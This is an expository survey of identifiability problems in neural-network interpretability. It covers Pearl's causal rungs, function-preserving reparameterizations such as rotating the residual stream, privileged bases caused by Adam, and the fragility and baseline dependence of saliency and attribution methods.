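Interpretability researchers face identification problems even though they can read every weight and set almost any internal value, which gives them a large advantage over economists. The problems remain because an explanation is simpler than the network, and several simplifications can be equally good.

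*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* puts this formally. An interpretability task has three parts: a distribution $\mu$ of queries about the network, a class $\mathcal{E}$ of explanations the analyst will accept, and a measure $D$ of error. The overall error of an explanation $e$ is

$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\big[D\big(q(f), S_e(q)\big)\big]$$

where $q(f)$ is the network's actual answer to query $q$ and $S_e(q)$ is the answer derived from the explanation. The task is identifiable if exactly one explanation in the class has the lowest error, apart from symmetries that the analyst has accepted in advance. With the duplicated inputs, if every query uses equal inputs, a whole line of weights ties for first place. Adding a query with inputs (1, 0) leaves a single winner. More varied queries help to separate explanations but require more experiments, and a more flexible class of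 explanations makes ties more likely.

Sometimes no experiment can single out one explanation. Imagine a network that computes its answer along two parallel paths of equal size, A and B, which always agree, and outputs the larger result. Either path alone reproduces every output. Even if an analyst knows everything about the network, including the exact effect of removing A, B or both, "the smallest circuit that reproduces the output" still has two answers. She can get a unique answer by changing the question, for example by asking for every path that is sufficient alone. For the same reason, *Dead Salmons* treats the effect of a specified intervention on a component as identifiable, but not the claim that the mechanism is located in that component.

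### Association, intervention and counterfactual

Joshi and colleagues want every interpretability claim to specify the estimand, the class of interventions that the evidence covers, and the equivalence class that remains. They illustrate why the interventions matter with two iron filings, one of them magnetised. Looking at the filings or weighing them will never tell them apart, but a magnet will. Likewise, two explanations may be equivalent under the experiments a researcher has run but distinguishable under others.

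They sort the claims by the three rungs of computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder. Evidence from one rung does not justify claims on a higher one. Their running example is a chatbot's refusal of harmful requests.

On the rung of association, the researcher only observes, asking whether the activation $h$ at some layer predicts refusal, that is, whether $p(\text{refusal} \mid h)$ differs from $p(\text{refusal})$. An accurate probe provides this kind of evidence, since it shows only that refusal can be decoded from the layer.

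On the rung of intervention, she replaces the activation with a value $\tilde{h}$ of her choosing, lets the rest of the network run, and compares

$$p\big(\text{refusal} \mid do(h := \tilde{h})\big)$$

with the ordinary refusal rate. The symbol $do$ marks a value that she has set instead of merely observed. If the rate changes, she may conclude that intervening at this layer changes refusal under the conditions she tested. She may not conclude that she has found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold for new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals.

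A counterfactual question is about one past event. For example, after a jailbreak succeeds, a researcher might ask which change to the activations would have made the model refuse that prompt. The answer justifies a claim only about that run, not about other prompts. Pearl's method for answering such questions has three steps: infer the background conditions from what happened, change the variable of interest, and recompute the outcome with the background conditions held fixed. Joshi and colleagues argue that activation patching performs only the second step because it has no model of the background conditions, so they place it on the rung of intervention.

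This restriction seems too strict for questions about activations themselves. *Dead Salmons* treats the network as its own causal model, with the input as the only background condition. If the prompt is fixed and the chatbot always picks the most probable token, there is no background left to infer, so rerunning the network with one activation changed gives the counterfactual outcome. The restriction makes more sense for concepts. To find out whether the chatbot would have refused if it had not classified a request as fiction, a researcher needs to know which activations carry that classification and what else would have changed with them. Joshi and colleagues themselves list as an open question the conditions under which patching matches a true counterfactual.

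They distinguish two ways a claim can go beyond its evidence. In a rung mismatch, the claim needs a stronger kind of evidence, as when a researcher trains a probe and reports that a direction controls refusal. In an identification gap, the evidence is the right kind but fits several explanations, as when she patches a set of components and calls it "the circuit". Intervening instead of observing can fix the mismatch, but the two parallel paths show that it may not close the gap.

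To see how common such claims are, Joshi and colleagues ran a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers. Eight language models rated the claims twice, once for the rung of the method and once for the rung the wording suggested. Seven of the models finished, and agreement among them was moderate. Of the 185 claims with valid scores, 53.5 per cent had wording above the rung of the method, and 12.4 per cent had wording two rungs above it. These figures measure how claims are worded more than whether they are wrong. The raters gave a hedged claim such as "may encode" the same rung as an unhedged one, and many researchers use "encodes" loosely to mean "is decodable from". When the team reclassified 12 claims that rested only on conventional phrases such as "the circuit", the share of claims worded above the rung of their method fell to 47 per cent.

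### Defining interpretability by symmetries

A rival proposal starts from the person who uses the explanation. In *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (2026), Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues argue that existing definitions of interpretability give no way to test for it or design for it, and they propose defining it by symmetries. A symmetry is a transformation that leaves something unchanged. For example, flipping the sign of $z$ leaves $|z|$ the same (*The Standard Interpretable Model*, 2026).

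Their central condition, inference equivariance, holds if a user reaches the same result by two routes. She can translate the input into her own terms and predict the output with her mental model, or she can run the real model and translate its output. Checking this for every possible input is hopeless, since even a black-and-white image of 10 by 10 pixels has about $10^{30}$ versions. The remaining three conditions make the check manageable and the result meaningful:

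- Information invariance: the model can compress its input to a much smaller summary without losing anything relevant to the output.
- Concept-closure invariance: translation between the model's concepts and the user's preserves their meaning, as "black" to "noir" does and "black" to "un" does not.
- Structural invariance: the model belongs to a family that the user can reason about. A student who thinks only in weighted sums cannot simulate a model that answers yes when exactly one of two inputs is on, but a researcher who also thinks in sums with a bend in them can.

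By these standards, Barbiero and colleagues reject saliency maps over pixels because they provide no compressed summary, and SAEs because they lack a well-defined structure a user could reason with.

Joshi and colleagues object that the proposal does not work out how breaking a symmetry would lead to the failures researchers see in their methods. They also object that it risks a streetlight effect, in which researchers who look only for structure that suits human concepts may overlook structure that affects the model's behaviour. Barbiero and colleagues answer a different criticism, that no universal definition can suit every user, by pointing out that three of their four conditions refer explicitly to a particular user.

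The duplicated inputs show why predictability cannot replace identifiability. A user who believes the weights are (1, 1) predicts every target correctly as long as the inputs stay equal. She satisfies inference equivariance on those inputs with the wrong weights, and can discover her mistake only when one input changes without the other. Barbiero and colleagues accept that predicting a model's outputs is not enough to understand its internal behaviour, but their remedy of restricting the model's form does not help here, because (1, 1) and (2, 0) have the same form. Identifiability is not enough either, because a unique answer may be unintelligible. Hendry, Lu and Mizon (2001) made a similar distinction in economics in *Model Identification and Non-unique Structure*. They treated uniqueness, correspondence to reality and interpretability as three separate aspects of identification, and warned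 that analysts can misread even a correctly identified model.

Joshi and colleagues grant that the two approaches complement each other. A researcher chooses symmetries to specify which changes to a network's internal description should leave her explanation the same, and she learns from an identifiability result which changes she cannot detect with her evidence.

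## Reparameterization: changing the coordinates but not the outputs

A researcher who wants her explanation to ignore irrelevant changes to a network's internal description first needs to know which changes are irrelevant. The clearest candidates are changes to the weights that leave every output alone. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, defines a function-preserving reparameterization as a transformation $T$ of the weights $\theta$ for which

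$$f_{T(\theta)}(x) = f_\theta(x) \quad \text{for every input } x$$

In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) call two sets of weights that give the same outputs for every input observationally equivalent, a term econometricians also use. Someone who can only send inputs and read outputs cannot tell the two networks apart, but an auditor with the files can, because the weights differ and usually the activations do too.

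### Reordering, rescaling and rotating

The simplest case is reordering. Take a layer that computes $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_1x + b)$ and passes $W_2h$ to the next. A permutation matrix $P$ changes the order of the hidden units if we replace the weights by

$$W_1' = PW_1, \qquad b' = Pb, \qquad W_2' = W_2P^\top$$

ReLU treats each entry separately, so the new hidden activation is $Ph$. Unit 7 may now be unit 412, but the next layer still receives $W_2P^\top Ph = W_2h$.

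ReLU also allows rescaling, because $\mathrm{ReLU}(cz) = c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ for any positive $c$. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights and offset by $c$ and its outgoing weights by $1/c$ doesn't change the output. For example, a unit with activation 0.4 and outgoing weight 5 contributes 2 to the next layer. With $c = 10$, its activation becomes 4 and its outgoing weight 0.5, so it still contributes 2. Attention heads can be rescaled in a similar way. A head multiplies a query vector by a key vector to compute how much one token draws on another, so scaling the queries up and the keys down by the same factor leaves the result unchanged.

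The third case is rotation, and it applies to the transformer's residual stream. Let $Q$ be an orthogonal matrix, meaning that $Q^\top Q = I$ (a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection). Multiply every matrix that writes to the stream by $Q$, including the one that turns tokens into vectors, and let every matrix that reads from the stream undo it:

$$h' = Qh, \qquad W_{\text{write}}' = QW_{\text{write}}, \qquad W_{\text{read}}' = W_{\text{read}}Q^\top$$

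Each component then reads $W_{\text{read}}Q^\top Qh = W_{\text{read}}h$, which is what it read before. Adding transformed vectors in the stream gives the transformed sum, since $Qa + Qb = Q(a + b)$.

Transformers also normalise the stream before each component reads it, and the type of normalisation limits which rotations will work. RMSNorm divides the vector by a measure of its length. Rotation doesn't change length, so rotating before or after normalising gives the same result, and Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, proved that any orthogonal matrix preserves the outputs of a network with RMSNorm. Many versions of RMSNorm also multiply each coordinate by a learned scale, which engineers must move into the adjacent weights before rotating. LayerNorm subtracts the average of the vector's entries before dividing, so it treats the all-ones direction differently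 from every other. For LayerNorm networks, Karasan (2026), in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, allows only rotations that leave that direction fixed, $R\mathbf{1} = \mathbf{1}$. Ashkboos and colleagues avoid this restriction by moving the subtraction into the weights that write to the stream, which turns a LayerNorm network into an RMSNorm network with the same outputs, so any rotation works.

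Engineers already make such coordinate changes for practical reasons. Ashkboos and colleagues rotate a model before deleting its least important directions to save memory, and *QuaRot* (2024) rotates models so that they run better on 4-bit numbers. An auditor could easily receive a checkpoint somebody rotated for reasons unrelated to interpretability.

### How a true statement about unit 1 becomes false

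Imagine a residual stream with two coordinates. The first is 1 when a text is in French and 0 when it is in English. The second is 1 for questions and 0 for statements. A later component reads the stream with weights (2, 0), so it outputs 2 for French and 0 for English. Now rotate the stream by 45 degrees:

$$Q = \frac{1}{\sqrt 2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The reading weights become (1.41, 1.41).

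| Text | Stream before | Stream after | Output before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| English statement | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| French statement | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) | 2 |
| English question | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) | 0 |
| French question | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) | 2 |

Before the rotation, unit 1 encodes the language. Afterwards, it is zero for both English statements and French questions, so you can't tell the language from that value. The rotation doesn't change the network's output in any row.

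This suggests a criterion, which Karasan states for measurements of activations. A researcher can read a statistic as a property of the network's function only if its value stays the same under every function-preserving reparameterization that the architecture allows. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives an earlier version, the axiom of implementation invariance, which requires two networks with equal outputs on all inputs to receive identical attributions. Plain input gradients satisfy this axiom because the derivative of the output with respect to the input doesn't depend on how the network computes the output. DeepLift and layer-wise relevance propagation, which pass finite differences back through the layers, violate the axiom.

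The criterion is easy to meet, since a measure that gives every network the same value satisfies it. Researchers who study why networks perform well on new data disagree about whether it is even required. One popular hypothesis held that networks generalize well when the error stays low in a wide region around the trained weights. Dinh and colleagues used the ReLU rescaling to make such a region look arbitrarily sharp without changing any predictions. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) therefore treats invariance to rescaling as necessary for a measure of sharpness, while *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) calls it desirable and keeps some measures that lack it. The looser view is reasonable for prediction. A measure that depends on coordinates might still correlate with performance among networks trained by the same procedure, although the correlation wouldn't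 make it a property of the function.

### Which quantities survive which changes

Rotation preserves inner products because $(Qu)^\top(Qv) = u^\top Q^\top Qv = u^\top v$. It therefore also preserves lengths, cosine similarities, and the singular values of a table of activations, which describe how far the activations spread along their main directions. Cain (2026) points out in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* that when a purely linear map reads a layer, any invertible matrix $D$ can replace the rotation if the next weights absorb $D^{-1}$. Inner products then become $u^\top D^\top Dv$, which can differ from $u^\top v$.

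| Quantity | Reordering units | Rescaling ReLU units by different factors | Rotating the stream | Any invertible map before a linear readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation of unit 1 | Moves to another unit | Changes | Changes | Changes |
| Inner product of two activations | Same | Changes | Same | Changes |
| Cosine similarity of two activations | Same | Changes | Same | Changes |
| Singular values of a set of activations | Same | Change | Same | Change |
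| Rank (number of independent directions) | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Gradient of the output with respect to the input | Same | Same | Same | Same |

Cain measured the last column's effect on cosine similarity. In a small network that recognises handwritten digits, an invertible map left every prediction the same but changed the cosine similarity between pairs of activations by 0.13 on average. An activation's ten nearest neighbours before and after the map had a mean Jaccard index of 0.72, so roughly one or two of the ten changed. The index was almost the same for a small photo classifier.

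Engineers often use gradients with respect to the weights to decide which attention heads matter, but these gradients are more fragile. Scaling a head's query weights up by $c$ shrinks the gradient for those weights by the same factor. Kim proved that, as long as no gradient is zero, choosing a separate factor for each head can produce any ranking of the heads. A company could therefore make a particular head look unimportant without changing any outputs.

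In 66 tests on layers of text classifiers, Kim found that rescaling typically left only one of the three top-ranked heads in the top three. In the most striking case, Kim took a model that judges whether film-review sentences are positive and removed the 22 lowest-ranked heads under each of two sets of coordinates. The two lists differed in four heads, and the pruned models scored 50.92 per cent, which is close to chance, and 94.84 per cent. Kim chose the scaling factors, and they created a much larger imbalance than Kim found in the public checkpoints examined. Mild factors still produced a gap of almost 18 points on another task. Ranking heads by how much removing each one changed the output gave the same top three every time.

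### Parallel analysis and the choice of coordinates

Karasan's study examines how one coordinate-dependent statistic would affect the decisions people base on it. The statistic comes from parallel analysis, a standard way to decide how many directions in a data set reflect real structure. The activations for $n$ tokens form a table $X$, with one column per coordinate and each column centred on zero. The eigenvalues of the covariance matrix $S = \frac{1}{n}X^\top X$ give the variance along each main direction. To estimate how large these would be by chance, the program shuffles each column separately, which destroys any relationship between columns but keeps the values within each. It repeats this many times, then counts the leading directions whose variance exceeds the 95th percentile of the shuffled results, stopping at the first that fails.

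Rotating the stream leaves the real eigenvalues unchanged, but it changes the shuffled ones. The average covariance matrix after shuffling keeps only the diagonal of the original:

$$\mathbb{E}[S^{\text{shuffled}}] = \mathrm{diag}(S), \qquad \text{and after a rotation } R: \quad \mathrm{diag}(R^\top SR)$$

Suppose two coordinates have variances 4 and 0. Shuffling the first column only changes the order of its values, so the largest shuffled eigenvalue is also 4. The largest real eigenvalue doesn't exceed it, so the program counts no directions. After a 45-degree rotation, each column has a variance of 2 and the two are perfectly correlated. The real eigenvalues are still 4 and 0. Shuffling now breaks the correlation, so with many tokens the largest shuffled eigenvalue is only a little above 2, and the program counts one direction.

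A more sophisticated shuffle would not help, because Karasan proved that no procedure using only $X$ can keep the values in every column, rotate along with the data and also change the covariance. The proof requires the full set of rotations, so it applies to RMSNorm networks. For LayerNorm networks, Karasan constructed a separate example in which the count goes from zero to one.

In the experiments, a language model read a passage that either did or did not contain the evidence for a given answer. Parallel analysis picked out the main directions of the passage's activations, and a score measured how much of the answer's activations lay along them. The program classified the passage as containing the evidence if the score passed a threshold. Karasan tested five models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters, four with RMSNorm and one with LayerNorm, on questions from three domains: company filings,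 scientific papers and a general set that requires combining documents. Karasan applied five rotations to each model in all three domains, for a total of 75 comparisons of 100 passages each. On ten test prompts, the rotated models produced the same text as the originals, and their logits differed only by amounts the size of rounding errors.

In the median comparison, the number of directions changed for 79 per cent of passages, usually by two or three out of about 39. This changed the classification of 26 per cent of passages in the median comparison and 44 per cent in the worst.

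The shuffling is random, so Karasan also reran the analysis with a new seed on the unrotated RMSNorm models. The new seed changed the count for 74 of 1,200 passages but did not change any classifications. Rotating the same models changed a median of 29 per cent of classifications. An auditor who only reran the analysis, even with a new seed, would therefore have found the classifications reliable.

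The full program also divides each coordinate by its standard deviation. That step depends on the coordinates too, which complicates the diagnosis, so Karasan ran a version that only centred the columns. In this version, the eigenvalues of the real data matched before and after rotation, up to rounding, so only the shuffled reference could change the count. The count changed for 1,141 of the 1,200 passages.

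This study deliberately used rotations that mix the coordinates thoroughly. They lowered the count about four times as often as they raised it, but another family of rotations might produce different rates. The models are also small, and the seed test was a single rerun. However, the counts still disagreed across 72 combinations of settings, including some with four times as many shuffles. Two alternative scores built from inner products changed by less than one ten-millionth under rotation and separated the two kinds of passage about as well as the count did. None of the scores was much better than the probability the model assigned to the answer.

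### Are the stored coordinates special?

An auditor might object that she has to assess one particular checkpoint, not its rotated copies. The company or its training program set these coordinates, and they may be meaningful.

In some layers, the architecture does single out individual units. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown and colleagues, 2022) works out which invertible matrices, applied before each common nonlinearity, can be undone by a matrix after it. For ReLU, the only ones are reorderings combined with positive rescalings. A 45-degree rotation before a ReLU, for example, sends both (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) to (0, 0.71), and no later weights could separate them. The hidden units of a ReLU layer are therefore fixed up to order and positive scale, so no permitted change can make the claim "some unit in this layer responds to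 French" false.

Godfrey and colleagues also tested whether the special coordinates are easier to interpret. They counted how many units of the image network ResNet-50 matched a concept from a fixed list, and the number fell as they rotated the activations. When they trained the network without the ReLU at the end of each block, rotation made no such difference. This supports looking at single units in layers that have an elementwise nonlinearity. However, the networks without that ReLU had far fewer interpretable units before rotation, so the number had less room to fall.

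The residual stream has no such nonlinearity, and for some time researchers expected its coordinates to be arbitrary. Then Tim Dettmers reported that in large transformers a few coordinates hold values up to 20 times larger than any other. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) investigated the cause in a 200-million-parameter model. They measured the kurtosis of an activation's entries, or how heavy the tails of their distribution are, which should be about 3 if features point in random directions. The kurtosis was far higher, but fell to almost exactly 3 when they rotated the activations.

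The outliers also appeared with a version of RMSNorm, which ruled out LayerNorm as the cause. Rounding error was unlikely to be the cause, since rotating the trained model hardly affected its performance. That left Adam, the usual training algorithm for transformers, as the main candidate.

Adam divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradient. On the first update, this makes every weight's step the same size, so a gradient of (3, 1) gives a step in the direction (1, 1). If we rotate the weights by 45 degrees, apply Adam and rotate back, the step is in the direction (1, 0). Plain gradient descent would move along (3, 1) with or without the rotation.

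Later experiments support the suspicion. *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, a study of a 12-million-parameter model, found no special coordinates after training with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) instead of Adam. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) kept Adam's running estimates but computed them in rotated coordinates, which practically eliminated the outliers. In *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, Singh (2026) trained pairs of small transformers to add numbers. The two networks in each pair computed the same function at the start, but one had rotated query and key weights. They stayed equivalent under SGD, apart from rounding, but diverged at the first step under Adam, and by the end the products of their query and key weights differed by 56 per cent. So the coordinates at the start of training can influence which network it produces.

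### Claims about the function and claims about the file

The objection is right that coordinates can have causes and consequences, but a statement about them doesn't necessarily describe what the network computes. Although Adam created the outliers in the residual stream during training, a rotation can remove them afterward without changing the outputs.

The auditor can handle this by deciding what each claim is about. "Coordinate 347 of the stream holds extreme values" is about the implementation, meaning the numbers stored in one file and the activations they produce. It can be true and important, for example to an engineer who wants to round those values to 4 bits. The auditor needs to record exactly which checkpoint it refers to, because it may be false of a copy that behaves identically. "This passage contains the evidence for the answer" makes no reference to coordinates, so a score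 is faulty if changing the coordinates changes whether it supports the claim.

Some claims about single units only need to be reworded as claims about directions. In the French example, the direction (1, 0) carried the language before the rotation, and $Q(1, 0)^\top$, or (0.71, 0.71), carries it afterwards. "Some direction in this stream carries the language" is true of both networks, and anyone who knows $Q$ can convert one direction into the other. If the company's explanation names a unit in the residual stream, the auditor can rotate a copy of the model, confirm that the outputs match, and rerun the explainer on the copy to check whether it returns the converted direction.

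## Saliency maps and small changes to the input

For a fixed network, image and score, a plain gradient map is the same on every run, apart from rounding. The derivative also has only one value, except where a ReLU's input is exactly zero and the software follows a convention. Rotating or rescaling the hidden layers leaves it unchanged. The map is therefore unique, but it shows only how fast one score changes when a pixel changes by a vanishingly small amount.

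### The choice of score

A classifier's decision depends on its probabilities, but Simonyan and colleagues differentiated a logit. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, showed that the logit's gradient can be almost anything while the probabilities stay the same. Add one function $g(x)$ to every logit. The softmax cancels it, but the gradient doesn't:

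$$\frac{\exp(S_c + g)}{\sum_k \exp(S_k + g)} = \frac{\exp(g)\exp(S_c)}{\exp(g)\sum_k \exp(S_k)} = P_c, \qquad \nabla(S_c + g) = \nabla S_c + \nabla g$$

Suppose a network with a two-pixel input has logits $3x_1$ for "dog" and $x_1$ for "cat". The saliency map for "dog" is (3, 0). Adding $10x_2$ to both logits changes the map to (3, 10), so the second pixel is now the brightest, even though it doesn't affect either probability. The rewritten networks in the previous section kept their gradients because they kept their logits. Here only the probabilities stay the same, so the two networks compute the same function only if we treat the probabilities, rather than the logits, as the output.

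In *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023), researchers altered the image classifier VGG19 without changing its output probabilities. Heat maps based on the logits then highlighted the upper left corner of the picture for every class, while heat maps based on the probabilities stayed the same. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) points out that two ordinary training runs could also produce networks with the same probabilities but different logits.

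Differentiating the probability avoids this problem but creates another:

$$\nabla P_c = P_c\Big(\nabla S_c - \sum_k P_k \nabla S_k\Big)$$

With two classes, the gradient of the probability $P_c$ is the gradient of the difference between the logits multiplied by $P_c(1 - P_c)$. At a probability of 0.999 that factor is about 0.001, so the map almost vanishes when the network is most confident. Srinivas and Fleuret warn that noise can easily dominate such small gradients, though they still advise against logit gradients. In practical tests, however, *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that gradient methods were better at localisation when they explained logits.

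Computing the map from the difference between two logits, such as "dog" minus "cat", avoids both problems, because $g$ cancels and nothing shrinks the result. In the example, this map is (2, 0) before and after the change. But the auditor has to choose the rival class, and the map for "dog" minus "cat" may differ from the map for "dog" minus "wolf".

Logit gradients often outline the object in the picture, which is surprising if they can be arbitrary. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that a logit is also a rough measure of how typical an image is of its class, so the dog logit's gradient points towards more typical dogs. To test this, they trained versions of an 18-layer network that classifies small photographs, some to make the logits a better measure of typicality and one to make them worse. They used each version's map to pick the least important pixels, replaced those pixels with the image's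 average colour and measured the remaining accuracy. Accuracy stayed highest with maps from the improved versions, which even identified the ordinary network's unimportant pixels better than its own map did. This supports the hypothesis, but it also means that a map can look good and score well because it reflects what dogs look like, while revealing little about how the network tells dogs from cats.

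### Steep slopes on nearly identical functions

Fixing the score doesn't settle how far a slope describes the network's behaviour. Take a function $f$ of one pixel and add a fine ripple, where $\varepsilon$ is a small number:

$$\tilde f(x) = f(x) + \varepsilon \sin\!\left(\frac{x}{\varepsilon^2}\right), \qquad \tilde f'(x) = f'(x) + \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\cos\!\left(\frac{x}{\varepsilon^2}\right)$$

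The ripple changes the output by at most $\varepsilon$ but the slope by up to $1/\varepsilon$. If $f(x) = 3x$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the output changes by at most 0.01, but the slope changes from 3 to 103 at $x = 0$ and from 3 to −97 at $x = 0.000314$. The original and rippled functions are equal at every integer multiple of 0.000314. Srinivas's *The Multiplicity Problem in Interpreting Model Internals* describes the general problem as two models that agree on infinitely many predictions yet have very different gradients.

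An auditor with the network's files can compute that the slope is exactly 103. However, that slope is accurate only for changes in brightness much smaller than anyone could see. When the pixel brightens by 0.1, the score rises by between 0.28 and 0.32, and a slope of 3 predicts this rise far better than 103 does.

### Fragile maps and fragile networks

The gradients of real networks can change almost as abruptly as those of a network with a deliberate ripple. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) were among the first to measure this, in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*. They took 512 photographs that the image classifier SqueezeNet labelled correctly and changed each pixel by at most 8 brightness levels on the usual 0 to 255 scale, while keeping the predicted label the same. They tested simple gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT.

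They compared maps using the Spearman correlation, which measures how similarly two maps rank all the pixels, and the top-1,000 overlap, which is the share of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels that two maps have in common. Randomly raising or lowering each pixel by 8 levels left an average overlap of less than 30 per cent for all three methods. Two random selections of 1,000 pixels would share about 2 per cent, because images for this kind of network have about 50,000 pixels. When the researchers searched within the same limit for changes that would disrupt the map, the maps changed far more, and in one example the bright region moved from a truck to a cloud above it. Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three methods to disrupt.

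Random noise changed the maps' appearance less than the figure suggests. Ghorbani and colleagues note that random changes did not substantially alter a map's overall shape, although small regions of it were sensitive. A method can therefore keep highlighting the same animal while the highest-ranked pixels change.

A linear score $w \cdot x$ has the same gradient everywhere, so its map can't be fragile. For other networks, a small change $\delta$ to the input changes the gradient by approximately

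$$\nabla S(x + \delta) - \nabla S(x) \approx H\delta$$

where $H$ is the table of second derivatives, which describe how fast the slopes themselves change. For a simple model with one nonlinearity, Ghorbani and colleagues showed that the largest relative change in the map grows with the number of pixels, because many tiny changes add up. They also compared the direction that most changes the map with the direction that most changes the prediction, for 1,000 small photographs, and found that the two can be close to perpendicular. A network can therefore give stable predictions and unstable maps.

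When a small change to an image changes its saliency map, both maps can be correct, since each gives the network's sensitivity at a different image. The maps differ because the network is fragile. Lim, Lee and Kim (2021), in *Building Reliable Explanations of Unreliable Neural Networks*, also attribute the problem mostly to the network. This defends the gradient as a measure of local sensitivity, but it doesn't help a doctor who uses the map to decide where to take a biopsy, because she needs a region that matters for every scan that looks like her patient's.

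### How curvature turns the gradient

A simple example is the score $\max(x_1, x_2)$, which a ReLU network can compute as $x_2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$. At the input (0.501, 0.500), the score is 0.501 and the saliency map is (1, 0). At (0.500, 0.501), the score is still 0.501 but the map is (0, 1), so changing each pixel by 0.001 moves all the importance from the first pixel to the second.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, explain such jumps geometrically. The inputs that give the same score form a surface, like a contour line on a hillside. The gradient points straight uphill, at a right angle to the contour. Someone walking along the contour stays at the same height, but the uphill direction turns as the contour bends. A step of 0.01 along a circular contour turns it by 0.06 degrees if the radius is 10, but by 57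 degrees if the radius is 0.01.

The measure of bending is curvature, which for a circle is one divided by the radius. If $h$ is the gradient scaled to length one, $d(p, p_0)$ is the distance between two inputs along the contour and $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest curvature nearby, then

$$\lVert h(p) - h(p_0) \rVert \le |\lambda_{\max}|\, d(p, p_0) \le \beta C\, d(p, p_0)$$

The constant $C$ depends on the weights. The number $\beta$ comes from softplus, a rounded version of ReLU:

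$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\big(1 + \exp(\beta z)\big)$$

Softplus bends sharply, much like ReLU, when $\beta$ is large, and curves gently when $\beta$ is small. The bound holds for softplus networks. In a ReLU network, the contours are made of flat pieces that meet at corners, where the curvature is infinite. The contours of $\max(x_1, x_2)$, for example, have a right-angled corner, which lies between the two inputs above.

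Distance along the contour can also be much greater than straight-line distance. Two images that look identical may therefore be far apart along the contour, and the bound then permits very different maps. For six explanation methods, Dombrowski and colleagues found barely visible changes to a picture that replaced its map with that of an unrelated picture, while the network's outputs typically changed by about 0.001.

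### Dependence on a baseline

Integrated gradients adds up slopes along a path, so no single slope can dominate the result. But the analyst has to choose the baseline image where the path starts.

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, tested this with two networks that classify handwritten digits. The first network read black as 0 and white as 1. For the second, they subtracted 1 from every pixel, so that black was −1 and white was 0, and adjusted the offsets in the first layer to compensate. With input weights $w$, offset $b$ and shift $m$, the new offset is $b - w \cdot m$, so each unit computes

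$$w \cdot (x + m) + b - w \cdot m = w \cdot x + b$$

Every later activation in the network is then unchanged. The plain gradient maps were identical for the two networks, but multiplying the gradient by the input gave different maps, as did integrated gradients with an all-zeros baseline. SmoothGrad gave different maps whenever the method it averaged did.

For a score of $2x$, the gradient times the input gives a white pixel 2 and a black pixel 0 in the first coding. In the second coding, the white pixel gets 0 and the black pixel gets −2, which moves the credit from the digit to the background. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros gives the same numbers, because zero means black in one network and white in the other. Kindermans and colleagues count this as a failure of the method. But if the analyst shifts the baseline along with the images, $x - \bar{x}$ and every slope on the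 path stay the same, so the map does too. The two maps differed because they compared the digit with different pictures. A report that calls its baseline "black" therefore avoids the ambiguity of "zero".

Stating which baseline was used doesn't justify the choice. A black baseline is awkward for explaining how a network recognises a black cat, because every black pixel scores zero. Kindermans and colleagues add that the effect of a baseline is harder to judge for sound and text, where people can't look at the result.

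A baseline can also interfere with a network's symmetries. Some networks give the same output when the picture moves sideways, wrapping around at the edge, and a sensible map should move along with the picture. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, score this by averaging over the set $G$ of such moves:

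$$\mathrm{Equiv}(E, x) = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{t \in G} \cos\big(E(t x),\; t E(x)\big)$$

Here $tx$ is the moved image, $tE(x)$ is the original map moved in the same way, and a score of 1 means that the two maps always have the same proportions. A plain gradient scores 1 on such a network, because moving the picture only changes which pixel each derivative belongs to. A method with a baseline also scores 1 if the baseline looks the same after every move, as an all-black image does. In one of the paper's examples, Gradient SHAP, which averages over several baselines, gave a clearly different map for a T-shirt after a move that left the network's probability unchanged.

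### Impossibility theorems for attributions

People often read a positive score as a sign that raising the feature would raise the output, and a score of zero as a sign that the feature doesn't matter. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that neither inference is safe for a large group of methods. The group includes integrated gradients and SHAP, a widely used program for Shapley values. Its members share two properties:

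- Completeness: the scores add up to the difference between the output for this input and the average output for the baseline.
- Linearity: if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

Suppose a lender's model has one feature, income, scaled so that the applicant is at 1 and the baseline is at 0. Model A is $f(x) = x$. Model B rises as $3x$ up to $x = 0.5$ and then falls as $2 - x$. Both give 0 at the baseline and 1 for the applicant, so completeness requires a score of 1 in both cases. But a small rise in income helps the applicant under A and hurts her under B, and someone who sees only the score can't tell which model produced it.

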